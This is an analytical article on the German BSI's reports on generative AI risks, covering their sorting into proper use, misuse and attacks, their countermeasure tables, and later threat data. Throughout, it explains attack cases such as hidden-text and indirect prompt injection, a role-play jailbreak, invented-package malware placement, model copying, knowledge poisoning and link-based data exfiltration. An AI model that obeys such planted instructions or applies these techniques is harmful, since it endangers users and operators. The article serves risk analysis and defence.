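# The German BSI's classification of generative AI risks: proper use, misuse and attacks

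## The BSI and its first report on language models, May 2023

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), publishes a report for companies and public authorities on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce similar new text, images or other content. The report has appeared in three editions, dated May 2023, April 2024 and January 2025. Since April 2024 the BSI has sorted the risks by whether they arise from proper use of a model, misuse of it or attacks on it. The 2023 edition instead organised them by reader and situation, which put some risks in odd places.

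### The office and the force of its advice

The BSI dates from 1991 and works under the Federal Ministry of the Interior. It now operates under a new BSI Act, part of the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), which implements a European cybersecurity directive in Germany. Section 1 of the act makes the BSI the central national body for information security and requires it to base its work on scientific and technical findings (lexmea, *BSIG 2025*, 2025).

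*Kompetenzen des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2024), by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, surveys the BSI's powers under the previous version of the act. The BSI sets minimum standards for the federal government's own IT, inspects federal communications technology, and may warn manufacturers, users and consumers about security problems. Beyond that, it mostly supports others, such as the police or the data protection commissioner. The research service also interpreted the term BSI "recommendation", in the narrow context of electronic identification methods, to mean findings, advice and pointers.

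That reading fits the AI report too. In its own magazine, the BSI (2023) called the first edition a position paper. According to its disclaimer, the edition does not claim to be complete and is meant to raise awareness and serve as a basis for an organisation's own risk analysis. A company that ignores the report breaks no rule. By contrast, the BSI's general security standard, IT-Grundschutz, binds the federal administration from 1 January 2026 and serves as a reference standard for business, according to Reinhardt's (2026) slides, *Know how2go IT Grundschutz zu Grundschutz*.

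The BSI's report is advice and has no legal force. The federal government still referred members of parliament to it when they asked whether Microsoft's plan to build ChatGPT into Office and Teams endangered data security, according to a printed paper of the Deutscher Bundestag.

The BSI wrote the report for companies and authorities that were considering language models for their workflows, and for developers of such models. It published a separate short version for consumers.

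### How a language model generates text, and why it invents things

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text that takes text as input and generates text. The network amounts to a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the BSI's magazine in December 2023, Tobias Alt and Anna Wilhelm of the BSI's AI security unit put the number of parameters in the billions or even trillions.

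In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment). The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of such steps, the parameters reflect which words tend to follow which. To generate text, the software runs the same calculation on the user's input, the prompt. It picks one of the probable next words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can produce different answers.

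Suppose a model is continuing the text "The town lies on the river". If the training data mentioned the town often, the right river gets nearly all the probability. If the town hardly appeared, the probability spreads over several plausible rivers, and the model picks one and states it just as confidently, without looking it up. This is why LLMs invent content, which is usually called "hallucination". BSI's *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI Language Models", 2023) explains that a model works from statistical correlations in text and has no reference to the real world, so nothing in the technology guarantees a correct statement. In answers to parliament that same month, the BSI (2023) said that developers design these models to answer every question, including those for which the training supplied nothing useful.

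Developers usually add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the model shifts towards the ones they prefer. The BSI discusses it as a way to suppress harmful outputs. This stage changes which answers are probable but does not add a step that checks them.

A language model is more likely to make things up when it has no access to live data or when the input is far from its training data, such as text full of misspellings, jargon or an unfamiliar language. Without live data, the model has only past texts to draw on, so a question about current events can produce a made-up report with made-up references. Fluent text also makes people trust the model too much, which the BSI calls automation bias. People had some reason to trust the models of the time, and errors are harder to catch when most answers are right. On a test of 15,908 multiple-choice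 questions from 57 fields, where guessing yields 25%, the best models scored 32% in spring 2019 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023.

### A report arranged by reader

The German text of the first edition is dated 3 May 2023, but the version history of the English edition, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues' *Generative AI Models* (2024), gives 15 May. Chatbots had been in the news since the previous December, and the BSI had run its own security tests on ChatGPT, according to another government answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's papers.

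In February 2023, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken and the company sequire technology showed that an outsider could steer a chatbot by planting instructions in the data it accesses. Koltermann (2023), in *Successful cooperation between CISPA researchers and IT company sequire technology*, credits this work with helping to prompt the BSI's paper. That is a press release from one of the parties, but the claim is believable because the BSI cites the study and discusses the attack in two separate places.

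The first edition covered only text models. The BSI noted that some models already processed images but expressly excluded them; later editions added images and video. The BSI limited the report to IT security and declined to comment on data protection law. After a short section on opportunities, such as detecting phishing emails or explaining flaws in program code, the report described the risks without numbering them.

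| Section | Point of view | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Use | People who use a model | Invented and varying answers; insecure generated code; outdated information; errors on unusual input; hidden instructions; confidentiality of input; dependence on the provider |
| 3.3 Misuse scenarios | People who face criminals with a model | Social engineering; malware; false reports |
| 3.4 Development of secure models | Developers with access to the model and its training | Quality and bias of training data; privacy attacks; adversarial attacks and indirect prompt injection; poisoning attacks |

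The report sorts risks by two different criteria. The sections on use and misuse are organised by who suffers the harm, while the section on development is organised by who can do something about it. The BSI says this last section gathers the points that developers can influence through access to the model and its training. This makes sense for many attacks. In a privacy attack, for instance, the attacker reconstructs training data through targeted queries, and that data may be trade secrets as well as personal details. Removing duplicates from the training data, which only a developer can do, is one of the best remedies because duplicates make reconstruction more likely.

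The classification causes problems when the victim is covered in one section and the remedy in another. Hidden instructions are the clearest case. In the section on use, the BSI describes someone who asks a browser's chat tool to summarise a blog post. The blog's owner, who collects e-mail addresses for phishing, has put white text on the white background, where the user can't see it. The text instructs the tool to follow any summary with an unobtrusive request that the reader type an e-mail address into a field on the page.

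The section on development returns to the same problem as "indirect prompt injection", a special case of adversarial attacks, which alter an input so that a model processes it incorrectly. The potential harm is greater here because, if the model can call plug-ins, an attacker may be able to send e-mails in the victim's name or read out data without having to deceive the user. The section also covers countermeasures. The only reliable one the BSI knew of was to restrict the model to the single task at hand, which removes most of its general usefulness. Filters, additional training and a confirmation button before the model triggers an action help in some cases.

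The section on use therefore described the problem without the remedy. It advised educating users, checking statements and editing texts before using them further, but none of that stops an e-mail that a plug-in has already sent. The BSI did include cross-references, and it suggested that users consult the development section when assessing a provider. But a company that buys a finished model and builds it into its own software can also add the confirmation button, and the report had no section for such companies, which are neither ordinary users nor model developers. In July 2023 the BSI issued a separate warning that described indirect prompt injection as an intrinsic vulnerability of models integrated into applications. In the advice Koltermann quotes from it, the BSI recommends that these companies assess the risk explicitly when integrating a model and have a human authorise critical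 actions.

Garbled input also appears twice, which shows that the 2023 report did not sort risks by intent. Under use, it is a weakness that users can trigger by accident through typing errors, though the BSI adds that they may also do so on purpose, for example to get past a social media filter. Under development, it is an adversarial attack, such as replacing an "S" with a "$", using a rare synonym or deliberately misspelling a word. The BSI notes that badly flawed input can have the same effect without malicious intent, and that the same measures help.

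By contrast, the report discusses biased training data mainly in the section on development. The BSI reasons that a model mirrors its training data, so developers should choose the data carefully, especially if machine-written text fills the internet and feeds a bias back into later models. Yet the harm falls on people other than the developers. Earlier in the same edition, the BSI names job applications, lending and parole as areas where the people involved would want an explanation of a model's output. An authority that buys a model to help with applications cannot choose the training data, and the section on use mentions discriminatory output only in passing, in the paragraph on countermeasures. The section on misuse also mentions hateful and propagandistic training texts, as one reason why models lend themselves to producing false reports.

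### Phishing and malware in early 2023

The misuse section begins with social engineering, in which criminals trick people into revealing data, bypassing safeguards or installing malicious software. The BSI was concerned that LLMs remove the signs people use to recognise fraudulent e-mails, such as spelling and grammar mistakes, even when the criminal barely knows the language. A single writing sample may be enough for an LLM to imitate a managing director's style in a message asking an employee to transfer money. Criminals can also personalise messages with little effort by using details from social networks. According to the BSI, users of dark web forums were discussing LLMs for phishing and spam, but there had been no sign of widespread use up to early 2023.

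The BSI was even more guarded about malware. Research from 2021 had already found that code-writing models could produce polymorphic malware, which is malicious code varied slightly to evade antivirus filters while keeping the same effect. The BSI also relied on an analysis by Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future. It reported that a popular LLM could write code that exploits critical vulnerabilities, steals data or opens remote access. Most of this code resembled what was already public, and it did not always work. The BSI concluded that LLMs might lower the threshold for inexperienced attackers and could help experienced ones improve their code. These findings cover the models' capabilities in early 2023 and are not evidence of how criminals had used them.

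The countermeasures have dated less than the threat assessment, because most of them do not depend on how good the models are. If style no longer shows who wrote a message, the sender can prove authorship with a cryptographic signature, and a company can require confirmation of every payment order through a second, authenticated channel. The BSI expected less of measures in the model itself, because clever rephrasing gets around filters and models without filters were already available. Tools for detecting machine-written text gave only a hint, and they were weakest on short texts and on texts in languages other than English, including German.

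### The answers to the Bundestag

On 24 May 2023, three weeks after the German edition came out, the Bundestag's digital affairs committee held a hearing on generative AI. The BSI answered most of the committee's 18 questions in writing and referred to its new report for details. It left five blank, including one on the next stages of the technology, such as AI agents.

The list of risks the BSI gave the lawmakers no longer followed the report's sections. It opened with the misuse scenarios, followed by a single list of risks for applications. One item on that list was susceptibility to AI-specific attacks, which covered hidden instructions, poisoning (tampering with training or feedback data) and the extraction of confidential information. Hidden instructions therefore appeared only once, as an attack. Bias was missing from the list and came up only when the committee asked about disadvantaged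 groups. The BSI then called fairness a basic concern and said that test methods were still being researched. By December, Alt and Wilhelm were summarising the same report in the BSI's magazine under three groups close to those of the 2024 edition.

The BSI favoured regulating AI according to its risk and application, and it welcomed that approach in the draft of the EU's AI Act. It saw no purpose in distinguishing generative AI from other AI or in setting separate thresholds. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, would take on duties indirectly, whenever an application of their model counted as high-risk.

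This is in some tension with the report. Inventing content and being vulnerable to hidden instructions are weaknesses of the model, whatever the application, and the BSI had found that the only sure protection against hidden instructions was to give up most of what makes a general model useful. Rules that apply to the developer only through high-risk applications leave the same weaknesses unaddressed everywhere else. The BSI could reply that a weakness matters only where someone relies on the output, which is also why it tells each organisation in the report to carry out a risk analysis for its own case. That reply is reasonable for a text generator whose drafts a person reads, but weaker for a model that can send e-mails.

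The committee also asked about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. The BSI supported the letter's demands for more safety research and faster work on governance, but it rejected the pause because it thought nobody could effectively monitor compliance. It preferred to inform the public and to keep such systems out of critical areas until they had passed effective tests. But it said in the same answers that there were not yet suitable criteria, methods and tools for testing whether AI systems met the planned requirements.

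## The three categories introduced in April 2024

In the 2024 edition, the BSI dropped the arrangement by reader. It numbered the risks R1 to R28 and grouped them into three categories: eleven that arise in proper use, seven from misuse and ten from attacks. The German text, BSI's *Generative KI-Modelle* (2024), is dated 27 March and the English translation 4 April. The BSI announced the guide on 10 April, according to DataGuidance's *Germany* (2024). Alt and colleagues wanted a document that was easier to follow and extend, since the BSI planned to add other kinds of generative AI later.

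| Category | Risks in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|
| Proper use (R1–R11) | Unwanted or biased output and verbatim repetition of training data; invented or poor content; outdated information; results that nobody can reproduce or explain; insecure generated code; wrong reactions to unusual input; excessive trust (automation bias); text read as an instruction; confidentiality of input; models degraded by machine-written training data; dependence on the provider |
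| Misuse (R12–R18) | Misinformation; social engineering; re-identifying people in anonymised data; gathering knowledge for cyberattacks; writing malware; placing malware; remote code execution |
| Attacks (R19–R28) | Privacy attacks: reconstructing training data, recovering text from its stored numerical form, copying the model, extracting chats and stored information. Evasion attacks: small changes to the input, prompt injection, indirect prompt injection. Poisoning attacks: tampering with training data, with the model itself or with user ratings |

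### Developers, operators, users and attackers

The BSI also defines four roles. A developer is anyone who works on a model, a component of it or the software around it. This includes people who only configure a finished model for a particular purpose, such as by writing standing instructions for a chatbot. An operator is a person or organisation with influence over the nature and running of a facility, a definition the BSI borrowed from the German rules on critical infrastructure. A user is anyone whose use of a product, service or application exposes or could expose them to an IT security risk. An attacker deliberately tries to disrupt an IT system, or to get into it to obtain information, trigger actions or use resources that are off limits to them.

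The definition of a developer now covers companies that build a purchased model into their own software. The 2023 edition had left out these companies, which will often be operators too.

The definition of an attacker is more confusing, because it covers people who attack any IT system, whether or not the system uses AI. A criminal who asks a chatbot how to break into a company's network is an attacker, yet the BSI classifies this risk as misuse. It uses the word "attackers" when describing four of the seven misuse risks.

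The BSI distinguishes misuse from attacks because in misuse the model still performs its original function. Someone who has an LLM write a phishing e-mail uses its ordinary ability to generate text for a harmful purpose. In the BSI's view, this exploits the model but is not an attack on AI "in the sense of IT security", even though the e-mail may well be part of an attack on the company that receives it.

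The chapter on attacks covers the three kinds the BSI considers most common. In a privacy attack, an attacker extracts training data, data the model processes in use, or the model itself. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with training data, the model's parameters or connected components so that the model malfunctions. In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an input to manipulate the model's output or get past its safeguards.

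In 2023, the BSI still called evasion attacks "adversarial attacks". A footnote in the 2024 edition explains the change. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but "adversarial attack" tends to mean any attack specific to AI, so it would be a poor name for only one of three kinds. The BSI therefore adopted the term used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and has kept it since. *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) describes a BSI guide on the subject. The term fits a hate message with spelling altered to get past a filter better than it fits a prompt injection (an input worded to make a model depart from its assigned role), because a prompt injection may have no filter to evade.

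### A sorting rule in two questions

The BSI does not spell out a rule for assigning a risk to a category. Its introductions to the three groups suggest one, though, especially in the 2025 edition, where Alt and colleagues describe proper use as use "with no harmful intent". Reconstructed from these passages, the rule consists of two questions:

1. Does anyone intend harm? If not, the risk belongs to proper use.
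2. If someone does, do they use the model as built? Then it is misuse. If they manipulate the model or make it give up information, it is an attack.

Code written by a model can fall into any of the three categories, depending on the cause of the risk. If a programmer asks for help and gets code with a security hole because the model learned from flawed public code, nobody intended harm, so this is a risk of proper use, R5 (2024). If a criminal asks a model to write malicious code, they are using an ordinary ability for a harmful purpose, which is misuse, R16 (2024). If someone has planted flawed code in the training data so that the model will reproduce it, they have manipulated the model, which is an attack, R26 (2024). A programmer who receives flawed code can't tell from the code alone whether someone planted the flaw.

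The wording about giving up information covers cases like model theft, R21 (2024). In the BSI's example, someone wants to sell a cheap program for summarising texts without paying to develop it. They send a large number of texts to an existing LLM, ask for a summary of each, and use the results to train a clone. The LLM works as its developers intended each time, but the BSI counts this as a privacy attack because the queries together copy the model's behaviour.

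### The invented package

R17 (2024), the placement of malware, is harder to classify. Programmers usually download some ready-made code as packages, by name, from public registries, and many now ask an LLM which package to use. An attacker can place malicious code in an existing package and hope that models recommend it. The BSI also describes a method that starts with a package that does not exist.

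The attacker reads programming forums to find common unsolved Python problems, and asks an LLM to name packages that would help. The LLM recommends "pakempf", which does not exist. The model has made up a plausible name, just as it may invent a reference. The attacker recognises this and publishes malware under that name on a public site, which the BSI calls "SchadHub". Later, a programmer with the same problem asks the same LLM, which again recommends pakempf and gives a command to install it. Because the package now exists, running the command installs the malware on the programmer's computer.

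First, the model invents content, which is R2 (2024), a risk of proper use. Someone then publishes the malware with malicious intent. Finally, an innocent victim trusts the model too much, which is R7 (2024), another risk of proper use. (The BSI calls this victim a "developer", but under its own definitions someone who merely asks a chatbot for advice is a user.) Under the two questions, the case still counts as misuse, because someone intends harm and nobody has tampered with the model. The BSI's wording also allows this classification, since it covers the misuse of models "or their features", and a tendency to invent names is such a feature.

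The "misuse" label obscures where the damage happens. The victim of a phishing e-mail may never have used an LLM, whereas an attacker who registers a name invented by a model and places malware under it reaches victims through their own proper use of the model. A company that reads the misuse chapter to learn what criminals do with chatbots could easily overlook this danger to its own programmers. The BSI's table of countermeasures also assigns ten measures to invented content and only four to the placement of malware, although this attacker would have nothing to register if the model never invented a name.

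The BSI took the idea from work that Bar Lanyado and others published in 2023. It is now called "slopsquatting", a name that *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation with Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested how often models invent software packages, using about 40,000 programming questions for each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Doubtful names were checked against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. In an earlier study with the same questions, commercial models from 2024 averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%. The best models have therefore improved little, while the one open model in the new test has caught up with the others. The five models had 104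 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of these names could reach customers of several providers at once.

The rate at which models invent packages depends heavily on the question. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented packages when modern coding models were given realistic tasks, and concluded that the danger lies in rare cases. In Churilov's test, questions from a programmers' forum produced fewer inventions than questions written by an LLM. A low average offers limited reassurance, because the attacker the BSI describes deliberately looks for problems without a known solution, where there may be no real package for the model to name.

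Exploitation seems rare so far. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented package names, and about six months later 25 of them had an owner. At least one of these had carried malware. He did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the test, but the registries had already removed that malware. Models that look a package up before recommending it might avoid the problem, but Churilov did not test any.

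Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already exist in the Python registry as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This is to be expected if the attack works as the BSI described, because the check succeeds once the attacker has registered the name.

### Three more overlaps

In 2023 the BSI described hidden instructions twice, once for users and once for developers. The 2024 edition also has two entries, but separates them by intent. R8 (2024), listed under proper use, covers the underlying weakness. An LLM does not distinguish instructions from other text, so it may obey an imperative sentence on a web page that it should only summarise. R25 (2024), indirect prompt injection, is classed as an attack because someone deliberately exploits this weakness.

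These categories can be hard to apply in practice because intent is not always clear. The BSI gives the example of a software engineer who sells a game called Makemerich and uploads a 20-page datasheet to a gaming forum. The middle of the datasheet, where hardly anyone reads, contains an instruction to tell interested users that the game offers the most exciting experience in years at an unbeatable price. Some teenagers ask an LLM to search the forum, and it recommends Makemerich, although similar games are free. The BSI calls this an attack, but the same instruction could be a clumsy note to sales staff that ended up in the wrong document. The LLM would react in the same way, and the operator of the search tool would need the same protection.

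Remote code execution, R18 (2024), is harder to classify. The BSI files it under misuse but adds that it often goes together with prompt injection, which it files under attacks. In remote code execution, an attacker gets code of their choosing to run on someone else's computer. The BSI gives the example of a website that solves users' mathematical problems by having an LLM write code, running it and returning the result. An attacker words the input so that the LLM writes code that encrypts a connected database or sends back its contents.

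Whether the case counts as "misuse" under the rule depends on how the operator set up the website. If the LLM will write any code on request, the attacker can ask for the harmful code, and the model does what its developers built it to do. If the operator has instructed it to write code only for mathematical problems, the attacker has to get around that instruction, which is manipulation. The same damage to the database would therefore fall into a different category because the operator had been more careful. In both cases, the more serious mistake is that the website runs code nobody has checked.

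The overlap is clearest when someone tricks a model into producing disinformation. In the BSI's example, the developers have instructed an LLM to give only harmless answers that it assesses as factually correct. A person asks for a newspaper article about a scientific study which found that domestic cats are dogs, and the LLM refuses. The person then claims to be an English teacher who needs a fictional article for a translation exercise, and the LLM writes it. Getting past a model's safeguards in this way is usually called a jailbreak. The BSI presents it as an example of prompt injection, R24 (2024), which is in the attack category. But the purpose is to produce misinformation, R12 (2024), which counts as misuse. If the model had no safeguards, the same request would be misuse but not an attack.

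This case also shows a weakness in the BSI's reason for the distinction. A jailbroken model still generates text, so in a literal sense its original function is unchanged. The distinction works only if "original function" means what the developers wanted the model to do, including the limits they set. Even then, a single incident can easily fit both categories, because most of the misuse entries describe a purpose, such as misinformation or social engineering, while the evasion entries describe a technique.

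### Whose intent, and which failure

The BSI designed the three categories to help organisations carry out a risk analysis, not to assign each incident to exactly one category. Organisations can use them to work out whose intent and which failure to plan for. In proper use, there is no opponent, and the organisation has to plan for the model's errors and for staff who trust them. In misuse, the opponent may use a model that the organisation doesn't control, so the organisation has to prepare for the results, such as convincing phishing e-mails. In an attack, the opponent targets a model that the organisation builds, runs or relies on.

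This defence succeeds when a model reads text as an instruction. An operator can estimate how often this happens by accident by testing the model on ordinary web pages. The result is little help in estimating the risk from an attacker, who will keep trying new wordings until one works. The operator therefore needs to assess the same weakness twice, even if some of the protective measures are the same.

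The classification also deals fairly well with jailbreaks, because the two entries concern different organisations. The company that runs the chatbot has to plan for the technique, whatever people use it for. A ministry or business that might be the subject of a false article has to plan for the article, whether the writer used a jailbreak or an unrestricted model.

The defence is much weaker for remote code execution and the invented package. In both cases the organisation at risk is using or running the model, and would naturally look under attacks or proper use. Cross-references could solve this, but they are incomplete. The entry on remote code execution refers to prompt injection, but the entries on prompt injection do not refer back to it, and the entry on invented content does not mention packages. An operator who reads only about attacks on models, or a software company that reads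 only about proper use, would miss the entry that applies to it.

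## The January 2025 edition and what has happened since

The third edition, dated 17 January 2025, keeps the three categories but renumbers every risk. The 2024 edition, for example, used R8 for reading text as an instruction, while the 2025 edition uses it for excessive trust. The BSI therefore added a conversion table for organisations that had based a risk analysis on the older list.

On the report's web page, Alt and colleagues promise continuous updates and name audio generators as a possible next subject. No later edition seems to have appeared. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security guidelines on generative artificial intelligence models*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists only the January 2025 version.

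| Group | Risks in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Proper use | R1 dependence on the provider; R2 loss of confidentiality of input; R3 wrong reactions to input, including text read as an instruction; R4 poor, invented or outdated output; R5 problematic or biased output; R6 insecure generated code; R7 results that nobody can reproduce or explain; R8 excessive trust (automation bias); R9 models degraded by AI-generated training data |
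| Misuse | R10 fake text, images and videos; R11 impersonation, including phishing; R12 gathering knowledge for crimes; R13 re-identifying people in anonymised data; R14 writing malware; R15 placing malware where a model may recommend it; R16 making an application run harmful generated code |
| Poisoning attacks | R17 tampering with training data; R18 planting false content in a knowledge base; R19 altering a model's weights or code; R20 corrupting the model that rates outputs during training; R21 tampering with software that prepares inputs |
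| Privacy attacks | R22 reconstructing training data; R23 recovering content from its stored numerical form; R24 copying a model; R25 extracting chats, standing instructions or stored documents |
| Evasion attacks | R26 wording a prompt to get past safeguards; R27 altering text to mislead an automated filter; R28 hiding instructions in third-party content (indirect prompt injection) |

### What changed from 2024

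The main addition was image and video generators. The BSI gives new examples for them but no risks unique to them. All 28 risks apply to text, and 21 also apply to images and video. For re-identification, R13 (2025), the BSI describes a photograph with a black bar across someone's eyes. An image generator can fill the gap with many different pairs of eyes, and the user can then compare the results with a large image database. For impersonation, R11 (2025), the BSI expects that criminals will be able to fake the video recordings some companies use to check a customer's identity.

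The BSI also ordered the risks within each category by when they arise in a model's life. Dependence on the provider, last among the risks of proper use in 2024, now comes first because it begins with the choice of model.

There are still 28 risks because the BSI merged two entries into others and added two new ones. It merged outdated information into output quality, R4 (2025), which loses little. It also merged the tendency to read text as an instruction into R3 (2025), incorrect response to inputs, reasoning that such a misreading is an incorrect response. That is true, but R3 now covers both a model that responds wrongly to a typing error and a model that follows an instruction on a stranger's web page. The second failure can do far more damage, and an operator skimming the titles could easily miss it.

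Both additions are poisoning attacks. Knowledge poisoning, R18 (2025), targets the documents a model uses when it answers. R21 (2025) targets software that processes the input before it reaches the model. For example, many image generators use an LLM to expand the user's short description. Someone who manipulates that LLM can make it add a brand name to every request, so the product appears in every picture even though the image generator itself is unchanged.

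In 2024, the BSI sorted evasion attacks by how the attacker changes the input. It now sorts them by situation, which splits one of the old entries. Misspelling words in one's own prompt to get past a chatbot's safeguards falls under R26 (2025), while misspelling a hateful post to get it past a social network's filter falls under R27 (2025). The post must stay readable for people, but the chatbot prompt can be a string of nonsense. The new arrangement is more useful for planning because filter and chatbot operators can each find their own case.

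### Twenty countermeasures and a table

The 2025 edition lists twenty countermeasures and states for each whether developers, operators or users can apply it. Only M4, M5, M6 and M10 (2025) are for developers alone, so a company that buys a finished model can act on most of the list.

| Concern | Countermeasures in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Choice and understanding | M1 select the model and operator by set criteria; M2 make outputs explainable; M3 detect AI-generated content |
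| Training | M4 manage training and rating data; M5 protect the integrity of data and models; M6 check data quality; M7 protect sensitive data; M8 train with human feedback; M9 increase robustness; M10 guard against model theft |
| Tests, inputs and outputs | M11 test comprehensively; M12 check and clean inputs; M13 check and clean outputs; M14 let the model retrieve documents |
| Operation and use | M15 limit access to the model; M16 inform people about the risks; M17 limit the rights of LLM applications; M18 handle sensitive data prudently; M19 log and monitor; M20 review outputs before using them |

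A cross-reference table has a row for each risk and a column for each measure. A cross means that the measure makes the risk less likely or limits the damage.

Indirect prompt injection, R28 (2025), has twelve crosses. Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming e-mails and can send replies, and an outsider hides an instruction in an incoming e-mail. Before buying the assistant, the company can ask how robust the model is (M1) and test the whole system, including its interfaces (M11). Developers can make the model harder to fool by training it with human feedback (M8) and on harmful inputs paired with harmless answers (M9). The software can remove invisible characters and put random characters or special tags around the user's request, which helps the model tell it apart from text in the e-mail (M12).

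If the instruction still gets through, the damage depends on what the application is allowed to do. The company can deny it the right to send e-mails, or require a person to confirm each one (M17). Cleaning the output (M13) blocks a less obvious way to steal data. A hidden instruction can make the model insert a link to an image on the attacker's server, with text from the chat in the address. When the user's program loads the image, the server receives that text.

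Explanations that point to the passage behind an output (M2), informed staff (M16), logs (M19) and human review (M20) help people notice that something is wrong. Limited access (M15) is relevant even though this attacker never logs in to the model, because it includes a cap on the computing power used for each request, and a hidden instruction can trigger requests that use a lot of it.

The BSI marks two measures against automation bias, R8 (2025): explainable outputs (M2) and informed users (M16). It is the only risk for which the BSI does not mark the choice of model and operator. Both measures rely on the user's judgement, which automation bias weakens. The BSI's description of M2 allows a language model to write the explanation, which may backfire because a fluent justification can increase the user's trust. The BSI does not mark the review of outputs (M20), perhaps because people who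 trust a model too much skip it.

The table doesn't show that hidden instructions are under better control than excessive trust. It contains no estimate of how likely or severe a risk is or how well a measure works, and readers can't tell whether a cross stands for a lower probability or for less damage. In the same edition, Alt and colleagues write that nobody can yet prevent manipulated inputs completely and reliably.

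The descriptions of the measures are more informative than the table, because the BSI uses "should" for what it strongly advises and "can" for what it considers optional. Under M17, for example, the BSI writes that operators and users "should" keep an LLM application's rights to a minimum and that operators "can" add a confirmation button. The table shows both as a single cross.

The table shows that R3 (2025), which now includes reading text as an instruction, is closely related to R28 (2025). Each has twelve crosses, and eleven are the same. The BSI marks better training data only for R3 and limited access only for R28. An operator can therefore largely reuse the same protection against accidents and attacks.

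The BSI also corrected an imbalance from 2024 by giving the placement of malware, which includes the trick with the invented software package, ten crosses instead of four. Other gaps remain, and the BSI says the table is not exhaustive. Its description of M20 warns about generated code that goes straight to a command line, which is close to the situation in R16 (2025), but the cell for M20 and R16 is empty. This may be because M20 is addressed to users, and the user of such a website never sees the code.

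### When a measure creates a risk

Some countermeasures introduce new risks, and the BSI gives retrieval-augmented generation, M14 (2025), as an example. A company stores its guidelines or legal texts in a knowledge base. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them in its answer. This reduces invented content and lets users check the passages. But the knowledge base also creates the risk of knowledge poisoning, R18 (2025), in which someone inserts a false document to make the model give a prepared wrong answer to a particular question.

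The table has no symbol for this side effect, so the cell where M14 meets R18 is empty, like those of measures unrelated to the risk. Human feedback has a similar side effect. Developers often use people's ratings to train a second model that scores outputs, and R20 (2025) is the corruption of that model.

The table marks only four measures for R18 (2025): choice of model, explainability, robustness and testing. The obvious protection is to control who may add or change documents. The BSI does recommend controlling access rights, but it lists this with IT-Grundschutz, its general standard, among the classic security measures. These come before the numbered list, so a company that worked only from the table would overlook them.

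### The judgement on malware

The 2024 and 2025 editions assess malware in almost the same words. The BSI saw no evidence that LLMs had noticeably increased the amount of malware. It also thought that successful malware requires up-to-date knowledge of programming, cybersecurity and computer science, and that generative AI could hardly make up for a lack of it.

The statement about quantity was weaker than it sounded even then. The BSI itself noted that it is hard to prove afterwards that an LLM wrote a piece of code, so evidence of an increase caused by LLMs would have been hard to find even if there had been one.

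The BSI's latest annual situation report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026. The rating of the national situation worsened from "tense" to "tense to critical", which the report attributes to AI and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. A year earlier, slides by Pasbrig, of the BSI's operational cybersecurity department, still listed AI-assisted attacks under "outlook", next to attacks on cryptography with quantum computers.

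The number of new malware variants sent by e-mail fell by 20%, according to BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). That figure leaves out malware that arrives by other routes, and attackers were changing their methods. Instead of e-mailing attachments, they increasingly break in through flaws in internet-facing systems. Such attacks rose by 48%, and scans for vulnerable systems rose by 57%. Criminals now take eight days on average to exploit a new flaw, the news agency dpa reported in *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*. The amount of malware has become a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers.

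The 2025 edition considered expertise the limiting factor in attacks, but this view has not held up because AI agents now provide much of that expertise. The BSI's summary now describes these agents, which are LLMs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, as a powerful part of attackers' infrastructure. They find vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and chain several flaws into new routes of attack. They also make it easier to spread through a network after the first break-in.

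Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support the same conclusion. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter in the Bundestag's lobby register, reports that models including Anthropic's Mythos autonomously carried out complex, multi-step attacks on company networks. The letter was written to press for political action and may overstate the danger, but the BSI reached a similar conclusion six months later.

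It is less clear how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI. The BSI says attackers have been turning to exploitation for several years, and Häger (2026), in *12. Kommunaler IT-Sicherheitskongress*, listed the growing exploitation of vulnerabilities among the previous situation report's findings. The BSI does not say what share of the 48% involved AI, and it expects that the strongest acceleration is still to come. The evidence shows that AI can now supply expertise that attackers lack, but not how many have relied on it.

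Organisations that still use the 2025 edition should therefore keep the malware entry, R14 (2025), but ignore its reassuring last paragraph. They should also read R12 (2025) more broadly, because it describes a chatbot that explains vulnerabilities to a criminal, who then has to do the work. An agent can do much of that work itself.

### Agents and hidden instructions

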